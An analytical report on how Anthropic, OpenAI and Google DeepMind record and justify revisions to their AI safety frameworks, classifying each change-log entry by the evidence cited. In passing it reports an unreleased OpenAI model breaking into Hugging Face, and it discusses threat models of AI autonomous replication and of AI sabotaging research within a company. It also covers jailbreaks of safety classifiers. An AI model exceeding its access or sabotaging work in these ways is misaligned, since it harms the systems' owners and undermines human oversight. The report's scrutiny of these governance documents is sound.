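# Change Logs in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks: Their Format and the Evidence They Cite

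## Safety frameworks, their revisions and how the reasons are classified

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities could cause severe harm, how the developer tests for them, and what safeguards it applies when a model has them. Among the companies that build the most capable AI models, Anthropic publishes the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. The companies began writing these documents voluntarily. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

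The companies also keep changing their frameworks, and issued fifteen versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Some revisions fix wording, while others change what counts as a dangerous ability, how often the company must test for it, or whether it has promised to stop if its safeguards are not ready. Each company records its changes in a different place and in different detail, and the reasons, where given, vary just as much.

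### What a threshold does

Safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, describes a model at the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A threshold is based on a threat model, an account of who or what could cause a given harm with an AI system, and by what steps. For cybersecurity, the threat could be a criminal who points the model at a target, or the model breaking into a system on its own.

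OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company explained the capability levels in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that announced the current version. A model with High capability, the lower level, must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development.

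That difference had practical consequences in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It then began to monitor every use of Astra with tools, and it kept a large share of Astra work on hold until that work could meet its strictest security requirements, as it reported on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI put the new monitoring system's overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

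If OpenAI reports that its next model falls short of Critical, the result alone will not show whether the model is less capable than Astra or OpenAI has moved the threshold in the meantime. In the same post of 18 August, OpenAI promised to change the framework so that it would "better reflect the capabilities of future models". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it.

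A company can have good reasons to change a threshold. The people who set it before any such model existed were partly guessing, and may have guessed badly. A company might also change it because the safeguards are expensive, which is a bad reason. Readers can use the date of a change to work out which rule applied to which model. The stated reason is an outsider's best clue to whether the company learned something or merely found the old rule inconvenient.

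A revision can change how binding a whole framework is. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risk below acceptable levels. In version 3.4 (2026), the company separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and states that it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. A statement that Anthropic complies with its policy could therefore be true in both years but mean quite different things.

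### The versions

| Framework | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 |
| | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 |
| | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 |
| | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 |
| | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 |
| | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 |
| | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 |
| | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 |
| | 3.4 (latest found) | 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta | December 2023 |
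| | 2 (latest found) | 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 |
| | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 |
| | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 |
| | 3.1 (latest found) | 17 April 2026 |

Anthropic issued nine of the fifteen, five of them in less than five months of 2026. OpenAI's rewrite had apparently not appeared by the autumn. On 1 September the company still linked to its April 2025 announcement when it mentioned the framework, and *Safety*, its newsroom page for safety posts, shows no new edition between 7 October and 9 November 2026. The evidence for Google DeepMind ends in late July 2026, when version 3.1 was the newest listed on the company's page *Our approach to safety*.

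The table omits OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which looks like a new version of the Preparedness Framework but does not replace it. The document, published on 28 May 2026, explains how OpenAI's practices align with legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation that the new document applies.

### Change log, release note and redline

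A change log is a dated list, inside the framework document, of what each version changed. Anthropic's policy ends with one that goes back to the first version, and in the policy's governance section Anthropic commits to recording there how each update differs from the one before. A log lets readers of the current text see which changes the company acknowledges, and any reasons it gives, without finding earlier versions. They cannot tell from the log alone whether it is complete, because an omitted change leaves no visible gap.

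A release note is a blog post or web page entry that announces a new version and summarises its changes. Examples include OpenAI's April 2025 announcement and the dated notes on Anthropic's policy updates page. A release note shows how the company presented a revision at the time to people who may never open the document. It usually has more room than a log to explain why changes were made, and sometimes it includes facts that the log lacks. The company also chooses what to emphasise and what to omit, so a release note is no better than a log for checking whether all the changes are listed.

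To see every change, a reader needs a redline, a copy of the new text with all insertions and deletions marked against the previous version. It doesn't explain why the changes were made. As of 1 July 2026, Anthropic's updates page (Anthropic, 2026) offered redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Readers therefore had redlines for small revisions but had to make their own for the two biggest. A redline of a complete rewrite is of little use because most of the text is marked, but a dropped commitment is also easiest to miss in a revision of that size.

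Anthropic also records some changes outside its policy's change log. Since February 2026 the policy has required a periodic public assessment of the risks from Anthropic's models, called a Risk Report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. The log already contains those changes, so including the report in the count would count them twice. Anthropic also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals for its safety work, and records completed or altered goals on a separate page, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Changing a goal does not change the policy, so it does not count as a revision of the framework.

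### Five kinds of reason

The classification asks of each change what sort of reason the company gave for it.

| Kind of reason | What qualifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cited evidence | The company names an evaluation, incident, expert or study that the reader can look up | In August 2026 OpenAI pointed to a security breach and to its tests of Astra when it announced a coming revision |
| Uncited evidence | The company appeals to testing, experience, feedback or research without naming a source | In April 2025 OpenAI credited "our own testing, insights from external experts, and lessons from the field" |
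| Argument | The company reasons from a threat model or from logic, with no empirical source | In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development, because such systems might outpace its ability to assess new risks |
| Clarity or convenience | The company appeals to clearer wording, flexibility, workload or simpler structure | In July 2026 Anthropic let a Risk Report describe its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, to avoid late additions at short notice |
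| No reason given | The company states what changed but not why | In April 2026 Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports |

The example of cited evidence comes from a plan, because OpenAI had not yet published the revised text, but it still illustrates the category well. The plan cites a security breach in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios and others reported on the breach, so a sceptic could read about it and ask whether the new rules would have prevented it, which isn't possible with a reason like "lessons from the field".

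The table orders the reasons by how directly they rest on observation, from most to least, not by quality. A reader can test an argument by thinking it through, even without data, but has to take an appeal to unnamed testing on trust. A well-made argument may therefore be more useful to an outsider than uncited evidence, even though uncited evidence is higher in the table.

Evidence, cited or not, is also labelled by source. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how well a safeguard holds, like the tests that led OpenAI to treat Astra as possibly Critical. An incident is a harmful or unplanned event, such as the Hugging Face breach. Expert input is advice or criticism from named or unnamed specialists. Research covers studies and technical progress. In October 2024, for instance, Anthropic dropped some detailed testing rules, reasoning that new research may make specific methods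 outdated. The fifth label, experience of running the policy, applies when a company tried to follow its own rules and found that something did not work. Companies can draw on this evidence most easily, since they generate it every time they apply the framework, but outsiders can rarely check it.

A separate mark records how each change affects the commitment. A change tightens the framework if it adds a duty, widens the scope of one, or requires safeguards at a lower capability level. It loosens the framework if it removes, narrows or postpones a duty, or makes one optional. Any other change leaves the commitment as it was. An entry that both tightens and loosens the framework carries both marks.

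The mark for each change depends on the framework's text, not on the company's description of it, and does not measure whether the world became safer. In version 3.4, Anthropic committed to disclosing when it redacts part of a public Risk Report, and added that its previous report already met this standard. The change counts as tightening because it made an existing practice an obligation, even though nobody at the company had to do anything differently. In version 3.1, Anthropic stated that it might pause development even where the policy did not require a pause, and explained on its updates page that this had always been true. Since a company is always free to do more than it promised, this change leaves the commitment as it was.

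The mark for whether a change tightens or loosens the framework is kept separate from the reason for the change, because the direction of a change does not determine whether a reason is given. The Trust's new power to request reviews is a tightening that comes with no stated reason. Anthropic did explain, at some length, the 30-day rule for Risk Reports, which loosens a duty.

### Rules for counting

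The unit is the entry, meaning one headed, numbered or listed change in a change log or release note. The log for October 2024 has eleven entries, one for each headed paragraph, and its general introduction is not counted. For version 3.1, Anthropic wrote a single paragraph containing three numbered points, which count as three entries. The first version of a framework has no entries because there was nothing to change. Remarks outside the list about typos and formatting are not counted.

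Each log entry counts as one, even when it contains several changes. For example, under one heading in its log for March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and split its threshold for AI research into two. Dividing such entries would also be reasonable, but it would require deciding how many changes every long paragraph contains, and two careful readers would reach different totals. Because entries are not divided, they vary greatly in size, which limits what the totals by developer can show.

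Many changes appear in both a log and a release note. Each counts once, under the code that the log supports. If the release note supports a different code, the difference is recorded beside the entry. If a company publishes a release note but no log, the entries come from the note.

An entry that gives two reasons is classified under the one higher in the table, and the other is noted as secondary. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it had models at the level below. It wrote that the promise would add needless complexity, which counts as convenience, and that thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, which counts as an argument. The entry is therefore classified as an argument. This rule favors the companies because it can only move entries up the table, so it cannot explain a low number of entries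 classified as cited evidence.

The last rule concerns entries that consist of a link. For version 3.0, Anthropic described the update in the log as "a comprehensive rewrite" and linked to a blog post for the changes and the thinking behind them. This counts as one entry with no reason given, marked link-only. The post counts as a release note, and its reasons are coded separately. Anthropic (2026) opened the post by saying it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years, then explained the thinking behind the changes. The opening statement on its own would count as uncited evidence.

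Two other ways of treating this entry would be worse. Counting the post's reasons as part of the log would credit the log with content it does not have, and a reader with a saved copy of the policy could not find those reasons if the link stopped working. Leaving the entry out would omit the largest revision in the policy's history from the count. One odd result of the rule is that the February 2026 rewrite counts the same as the "minor terminology changes" of May 2026.

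### One entry coded in full

In October 2024 Anthropic changed how often it had to run its full set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Its policy had required new tests after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with gains in the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling both would reach the threshold. The policy had also required new tests after three months of improvements made after the main training run, for example through further training on particular tasks. Anthropic kept the fourfold threshold and extended the three months to six.

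Anthropic explained the change in one sentence of the log, under the heading "Adjusted evaluation cadence". It had found that the three-month interval forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods.

The change has its own heading, so it counts as one entry. "We found" refers to Anthropic's own attempt to keep to the schedule, so the evidence is experience of running the policy. It is uncited because the sentence doesn't identify any round of tests, any test that suffered or any method that went undeveloped. The sentence also gives a second reason, that the schedule overloaded the testing teams, which is a complaint about workload and belongs under convenience. Uncited evidence ranks above convenience, so it decides the code. The change loosens the commitment because the company may now wait twice as long before this trigger requires a new round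 of tests. Anthropic may well be right that fewer, deeper tests find more, but the direction is coded only by what the company still has to do.

In a note on the updates page from the same day, Anthropic said it had reviewed its first year under the policy and found several places where it had fallen short of the full letter of its requirements. The first was that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The company wrote that the extra days had let its teams improve elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability in a test, and so produce better evaluations. It said that to resolve the issue, the new policy clarified an ambiguous definition of the interval and lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

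Anthropic's updates page says that a particular round of tests overran its deadline by a measured amount, a specific and slightly embarrassing fact that the change log does not contain. On this text, the entry narrowly qualifies as cited evidence, still under experience of running the policy. Anthropic did not name the model it had been testing or link the late results to the claim, so a stricter coder who wanted a separate document to look up would still classify the entry as uncited evidence. Under the counting rules, the entry goes into the total as uncited evidence, with the stronger code from the updates page noted beside it.

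The extra fact changes both the label and how a reader understands the revision. Someone who read only the log would think the company had tried a schedule and found a better one. The updates page also shows that the company had just missed the deadline it then extended. Both accounts can be true. But a three-day overrun does not by itself justify adding three months, and the case for doubling the interval rests on the claim that haste was making the tests worse.

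Anthropic came close to supporting that claim when it disclosed, in the same review, that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. These omissions could make a model look less capable than it is, and a rushed schedule might lead to them. But the company did not say that the schedule had caused them, and it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. It concluded that all the shortfalls had posed minimal risk, and that it needed more flexibility in its policies and a better process for tracking compliance.

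In the log attached to version 3.4, twenty-one months later, the entry on the evaluation interval still has no mention of the missed deadline.

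## Anthropic: a change log appended to the policy

Anthropic can record a revision in four places: a log at the end of the policy, dated notes on a web page, a launch post and a redline. The cumulative log takes up the last four pages of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic kept the log's old entries when it rewrote the policy as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It also published launch posts for the two largest revisions, versions 2.0 and 3.0.

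In April 2026 Anthropic promised to log future changes both on its updates page and in the policy itself. The two records mostly match, and their wording is nearly identical for versions 3.2 and 3.3. For version 2.2, the note on the updates page is shorter and refers readers to the policy's log for details. For version 3.1, Anthropic listed three changes in the log but only two on the page, leaving out one about how the company uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports. That change may be among the "smaller edits for style and clarity" that Anthropic mentioned at the end of the note, but someone who read only the page would not know about it.

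The page's list of redlines dates from 26 May 2026, six weeks before version 3.4, the newest, so it does not show whether that version has a redline.

### The 29 entries

The log has 29 entries through version 3.4. "Both" in the last column stands for tighter and looser.

| Version | Change | Reason | Effect on the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | "AI Safety Level" now means a set of safeguards, not a class of models | Clarity or convenience | Unchanged |
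| | The threshold for autonomous replication becomes a checkpoint | Argument | Looser |
| | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI development | Argument | Tighter |
| | A reasoned case that a model is far from a threshold replaces prespecified tests | Uncited evidence | Both |
| | Full rounds of tests every six months instead of three | Uncited evidence | Looser |
| | General testing requirements replace specific ones | Uncited evidence | Both |
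| | Standards for outcomes replace detailed lists of safeguards | Clarity or convenience | Both |
| | New scope for the security standards, with two protections dropped at the lower level | Argument | Looser |
| | Access controls and monitoring replace intensive red-teaming for trusted users | Clarity or convenience | Looser |
| | New reports on capabilities and safeguards | Argument | Tighter |
| | More internal critique and outside expert input | None | Tighter |
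| 2.1 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two | None | Tighter |
| | A promise to review all thresholds replaces a promise to define the next level's tests early | Argument | Both |
| 2.2 | More insiders excluded from the security standard | Argument | Looser |
| 3.0 | Complete rewrite | None (link-only) | Both |
| 3.1 | Automated research threshold reworded | Clarity or convenience | Looser |
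| | Use of internal feedback on Risk Reports | Clarity or convenience | Unclear |
| | Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it | Clarity or convenience | Unchanged |
| 3.2 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews | None | Tighter |
| | The Trust approves the choice of reviewers | None | Tighter |
| | Anthropic must brief the Trust regularly | None | Tighter |
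| 3.3 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons revised | Argument | Both |
| | Rules for risk updates between Risk Reports "refined" | None | Unclear |
| | Minor terminology changes | None | Unchanged |
| 3.4 | Automated research threshold revised again | Argument | Looser |
| | Unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, not all regular-clearance staff | Argument | Looser |
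| | Risk Reports may describe models as of up to 30 days before publication | Clarity or convenience | Looser |
| | Anthropic must disclose redactions | None | Tighter |
| | Several outside reviewers may each review part of a report | Clarity or convenience | Looser |

Some of these codes are judgement calls. An entry counts as clarity if Anthropic wrote that it had clarified something, even if the change also altered what was required. In October 2024, under a heading that begins "Clarified requirements", the company made a rule clearer but also changed its substance, replacing intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to break the safeguards, with access controls and monitoring for internal use and trusted users.

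The two revisions of the automated research threshold and the rule on splitting a review count as looser because they rule out a stricter reading that the old text allowed. Someone who accepts Anthropic's account of what it had meant all along would mark all three entries as unchanged. For the two entries marked unclear, Anthropic named the rule it had changed but didn't say what the change did, so a reader has to check the redline.

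### Arguments from a threat model

Nine entries offer arguments, which vary a lot in quality. One of the weaker ones concerns autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without human help. Under version 1.0, a model that reached Anthropic's threshold for this ability needed the stronger safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Version 2.0 turned the threshold into a checkpoint. A model that reaches it now gets further tests, and Anthropic speeds up its work on stronger safeguards, but the model does not need them yet.

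Anthropic acknowledged in the log that it had set the old threshold so that it would have one in place while it developed a better sense of the threats. It then wrote that it now believed these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard", but it did not explain why. It may have worked through how a self-copying model could do harm and found the early stages manageable, or its tests may have shown the threshold to be too low. The entry counts as an argument because its only stated ground is a judgement about the threat, but without the reasoning behind that judgement, a reader has very little to assess.

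Another entry from October 2024 gives a reason for only one of the two changes it describes. Anthropic dropped protections against attacks at scale and against distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on another model's outputs, from ASL-2, the lower security standard. It justified dropping the distillation protection by explaining that models stored under ASL-2 had not yet reached harmful capability levels. This is a fair reason to worry less about copies of those models, and it might also apply to the protection against attacks at scale.

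The entry for version 2.2 contains the most developed argument in the log. ASL-3 security had covered insiders, meaning staff who might steal a model, and explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It reasoned separately about the two kinds of danger that called for ASL-3.

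- For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. That is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests, than through theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway, so they do not change the level of risk much.
- For AI that automates research, the danger is generally that the system sabotages work inside the company. Nobody has to steal the model for that to happen.

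The weak point in this reasoning is the inference that few potential thieves means little added risk. A single thief who posted a model online would give an unlimited number of people access to it without safeguards, which is the outcome the first point describes, and the company could not patch the leak as it could a jailbreak. The argument could still hold if theft by an insider is very unlikely, or if jailbreaks are so common that a leaked model would add little risk. Anthropic offered no data on either question, but its argument is useful because a critic can tell which facts would settle it.

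Anthropic had been required to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff. In July 2026, version 3.4 lowered this to at least 200 employees, and the rest of those staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic reasoned that some information may be both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company, but it mentioned no leak or near miss. The reasoning is reasonable, but the change also narrows a check on Anthropic. The company must get an outside review when a report covers highly capable models and its public version omits too much for an expert to judge the risk. Company leaders or the Trust decide whether a report omits that much. The policy points to employees with the unredacted text as people who could object, and version 3.4 reduces their number.

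### A threshold revised in one clause

Anthropic wrote that it had revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3 "to better track the threat model of concern", and gave no further explanation. The entry narrowly qualifies as an argument because it refers to a threat model, but Anthropic did not describe the threat model or say what the old threshold had missed. A stricter coder would classify the entry as "no reason given".

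An older description of the danger seems to survive in the Frontier Safety Roadmap. In the edition of 19 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) still describes watching for models that could significantly help expert-backed teams with moderate resources, and for weapons that could do damage far beyond COVID-19. The passage directly follows an assessment dated 22 February, two days before version 3.0 took effect. The threshold in version 3.4 differs in two ways:

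- **Help from the model.** The model must be able to stand in for scarce human expertise. With it, a well-resourced team could design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.
- **Scale of harm.** The weapon's consequences need only be comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse.

If the Roadmap passage reflects the threshold as it stood before May, the revision tightened the policy in one way and loosened it in another. A smaller catastrophe now qualifies, but replacing a world-class expert is a higher bar than significantly helping a team. Which effect is larger depends on how models improve. Biosecurity experts could usefully debate this, but nothing in the log would prompt them to.

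### Experience, and the lapses behind it

Anthropic appealed to experience or research in three entries, all from October 2024 and all about testing. Those entries were general, and so was the launch post, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which credited "a year of implementation and learning". Anthropic gave specifics on its updates page, where it listed four ways it had fallen short of its own rules. All four concern testing, and one is the late round of evaluations.

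In the log, Anthropic justified dropping prespecified tests partly by writing that its most accurate tests change often. Anthropic's updates page describes one such change. The old policy had named placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously, and the company replaced them with tests that it believed better measured whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It did not amend the policy, though one reading of an ambiguous passage required it to.

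The weak elicitation was less directly connected to a change in the policy. Anthropic had already disclosed it in an internal report, and said it had begun to track such gaps systematically. Version 2.0 also dropped a rule that set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation, and instead requires Anthropic to match the effort it expects from potential adversaries. Anthropic did not say that it had missed the 1% figure, so the weak elicitation does not explain why it dropped the rule.

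The last lapse concerned a sixfold buffer, a safety margin to allow for models becoming more capable as training grew. In one domain, which Anthropic did not name, the evaluations were not explicitly designed to establish this buffer. The company had relied on observation and rough predictions because its methods could not produce confident ones. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later. Version 2.0 replaced the buffer with informal estimates of the effects of further scaling. In the log, Anthropic explained this change by saying that the science was immature, and did not mention that it had not fully met the requirement.

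These changes can be defended, since a company often discovers that a rule is unworkable by failing to follow it, and a buffer that nobody knows how to measure provides no protection. But each of the three entries relaxed or replaced a rule that Anthropic had just broken or arguably broken, and someone who read only the log would see only better methods. The numbers also let someone establish that the company had fallen short, which informal estimates do not.

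When the updates page is included, only the entry on the testing interval can be reclassified as citing evidence, because the page gives the length of the overrun. The entry on the buffer does not qualify because Anthropic withheld the domain. The note on the placeholder tasks comes close because it identifies the kind of test, but Anthropic did not connect those tasks to the log's claim about changing tests.

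Version 3.1 has a milder form of the same gap. On the updates page, Anthropic said readers had noticed that version 3.0 could be clearer about the threshold for automated research and the freedom to pause. In the log, it mentioned only "further discussion" of the threshold and left out the readers' feedback. Feedback from unnamed readers is uncited evidence, so counting the updates page moves both entries up at least one kind of reason. Outsiders apparently caught an ambiguity in the threshold within six weeks of its publication, which is a good argument for publishing drafts.

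### The reasons for the February 2026 rewrite

The log entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long, and one of them is a link. Anthropic gives its reasons for the changes in the launch post and in the policy's introduction. The introduction to version 3.4 still explains the biggest change, which separated what the company will do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic reasoned that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. Earlier versions of the policy had committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what others did. If it paused to meet that commitment while less careful companies carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The world could end up less safe as a result. Anthropic therefore concluded that it could not commit unilaterally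 to the strongest safeguards.

Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for, so the rewrite responds to a forecast. To accept it, a reader has to believe that competitors would not slow down in response to a pause, that governments would not step in, and that Anthropic's safety work depends on keeping a model near the frontier. These beliefs are plausible, but they are also convenient for a company that wants to keep building. The new policy partly addresses this concern. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it must delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether that condition holds.

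Anthropic gave a second reason in an appendix. Earlier versions of the policy had set out specific controls for each AI Safety Level. The company wrote that it had found such lists "overly rigid" for future models and preferred to say what a developer's safety argument must establish. This reason, much like those it gave in October 2024, is based on its experience running the policy and has no citation.

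In the launch post, Anthropic added evidence from outside the company, citing a report by the research institute RAND on the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The policy also uses RAND's scale of security levels. *Anthropic Unveils RSP Version 3 with Major AI Safety Overhaul* (Kim, 2026) reports that the post also pointed to slow wet-lab trials, which test what people can do in a real laboratory, and to stalled federal policy on AI safety. These reasons help explain why Anthropic found its old plan hard to carry out. Risks are difficult to measure before the next model arrives, and the governments that could bind every developer have not done so.

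Including the post moves the entry from "no reason given", the lowest category in the table of reasons, to "cited evidence", the highest. The new code overstates the evidence for the rewrite, because the counting rules put the whole entry in the highest category if one part of the explanation has a source. Readers can look up that source, the RAND report, but it is about security, and no study of security can establish what competitors would do if Anthropic paused, so the decisive reason for the rewrite is still an argument.

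*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the Effective Altruism Forum the same day, contains some of the frankest reasoning. Its author writes about the policy as "we" but says they are not speaking for Anthropic. The author expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some readers, and responds that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair point about the policy's text but a less reassuring defence, because a promise that its maker can withdraw when it becomes burdensome is worth less than most readers had assumed.

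GovAI's analysts took a position in between. They preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep. They also thought the new Roadmap and Risk Reports were valuable for transparency, though both still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting. They worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

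### Fuller reasons in the Risk Report and the Roadmap

Section 1.3 of the August 2026 Risk Report describes policy changes across three pages, arranged by subject instead of by version. It has headings for the automated research threshold, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, the coverage dates of Risk Reports, redactions, and governance and review. The change log covered the weapons threshold in a single clause. Changes to the updates between Risk Reports have no separate heading.

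The arrangement helps readers see how the rules for Risk Reports changed over several months, since the log spreads those changes across versions 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4. It is less useful for finding out when a particular rule took effect. Anthropic seems to have included the section by choice. The policy requires a Risk Report to cover changes to the Roadmap and noteworthy changes to safeguards, but its list of required contents does not mention changes to the policy itself.

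Anthropic explains its changes best in its Roadmap. By 19 October 2026, the Roadmap listed twelve dated updates to the company's safety goals, most with a reason. One update includes a measured comparison, and the policy's change log has none.

In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. In the bounty, Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways past the classifiers that screen a model's conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic said in advance that it would test this by writing a report comparing the two sets of findings, and that its own had to be more substantial overall.

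In October, Anthropic announced that it had met the goal with an automated system. It had run the system on eight questions from bounties held between April and September, against each of three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, for a total of 24 question-classifier pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. The system needed one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

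This is strong evidence, of a kind that a policy change could also cite, but it has gaps. Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself, and has only promised a fuller account. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows the original goal in full beside the announcement, so readers can see that the goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, while the reported comparison covers only biological ones.

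Anthropic also reported disappointing results. In May it postponed the first phase of a project on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September. It said it was moving people to more immediate security work, and that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. In October it retired a goal about keeping its models in line with Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how it wants them to behave. It had checked a sample of training data for conflicts with the Constitution and found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so it stopped running the process routinely. A later run also found nothing. It also admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than planned.

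Anthropic recorded even a typing error in the log. The May edition of the Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) gave the deadline for that security project as 15 September, and in July the company logged the correction to 30 September with the date and an explanation. The log uses more words for this correction than for the change to the company's threshold for weapons that could cause a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19.

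The most likely explanation for the difference is the form of the goals. When a goal has a deadline and a test set in advance, Anthropic has to say what happened, because readers will look for the result on a known date. The rules in the policy have no deadline or test, so Anthropic can change them at any time without having to report how well they worked.

### Anthropic's totals

None of the 29 entries in the log cites evidence. If the updates page and launch posts are included, Anthropic cited evidence for two of them, the rewrite of the policy and, narrowly, the change to the testing interval. Anthropic gave a reason for all ten entries that only loosen the policy, but for only two of the eight that only tighten it. A missing reason is therefore a poor sign that the company is hiding a loosening of the policy. Few people demand a justification for a new safeguard, and Anthropic seems to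 have explained the changes it expected people to question. It defended those changes mostly with arguments and appeals to clarity or convenience.

The columns on the effect of each change use only the reasons given in the log. The last column counts the reasons again, including those on the updates page and in launch posts.

| Reason | Entries in the log | Tighter | Looser | Both | Unchanged | Unclear | Entries with page and posts included |
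|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Uncited evidence | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Argument | 9 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Clarity or convenience | 8 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| No reason given | 9 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| **Total** | **29** | **8** | **10** | **6** | **3** | **2** | **29** |

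## OpenAI: an announcement and a one-time list of changes

OpenAI records its revisions both in an April 2025 blog post and in version 2 of the framework itself, which has a change log of 12 numbered items in Appendix A, on page 14 of 21. Someone who follows OpenAI's links to the announcement could easily miss the change log.

OpenAI's list covers only the changes in "this version", and OpenAI has not added to it since, whereas Anthropic adds to its list with each version. OpenAI may drop the 12 items in the next rewrite. It set out who must review and approve a revision, but did not commit to publishing a list of what changed. It also introduced the list with "Key changes include", so it did not present the list as complete.

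OpenAI does keep running change logs for system cards, the reports on tests and safeguards that it publishes with new models, but not for the safety framework that applies to all its models. The log in the GPT-6 Astra card has an entry dated 22 September for updates to some of the alignment evaluations, and one dated 29 September for an added appendix about a new product (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a change log.

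### The 12 items

The six bullet points in the April 2025 announcement partly overlap with the appendix. The last column shows how much of each change the announcement covered.

| | Change | Reason in Appendix A | Effect on the commitment | In the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How capabilities, risks and safeguards relate | Clarity or convenience | Unchanged | In part |
| 2 | High and Critical defined; "low" and "medium" dropped | Uncited evidence | Unchanged | Yes, but without naming the dropped levels |
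| 3 | Five criteria for which capabilities to track | None | Both | Yes |
| 4 | Persuasion removed; nuclear and radiological capabilities moved to research | Argument | Looser | Persuasion only; nuclear appears in its new place, with no mention of a move |
| 5 | New Research Categories | Argument | Tighter | Yes |
| 6 | More detail on how OpenAI draws out and tests capabilities | Clarity or convenience | Unclear | Yes, with a reason |
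| 7 | Safeguard guidelines for each risk | Argument | Tighter | In general terms |
| 8 | Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports | None | Tighter | Yes |
| 9 | New way to judge whether safeguards work | Argument | Both | In part, with no mention of the old method |
| 10 | Safety drills "deprioritized" | Argument | Looser | No |
| 11 | How other companies' models affect OpenAI's safeguards | Clarity or convenience | Looser | Yes, with conditions |
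| 12 | Governance process | Clarity or convenience | Unclear | In part |

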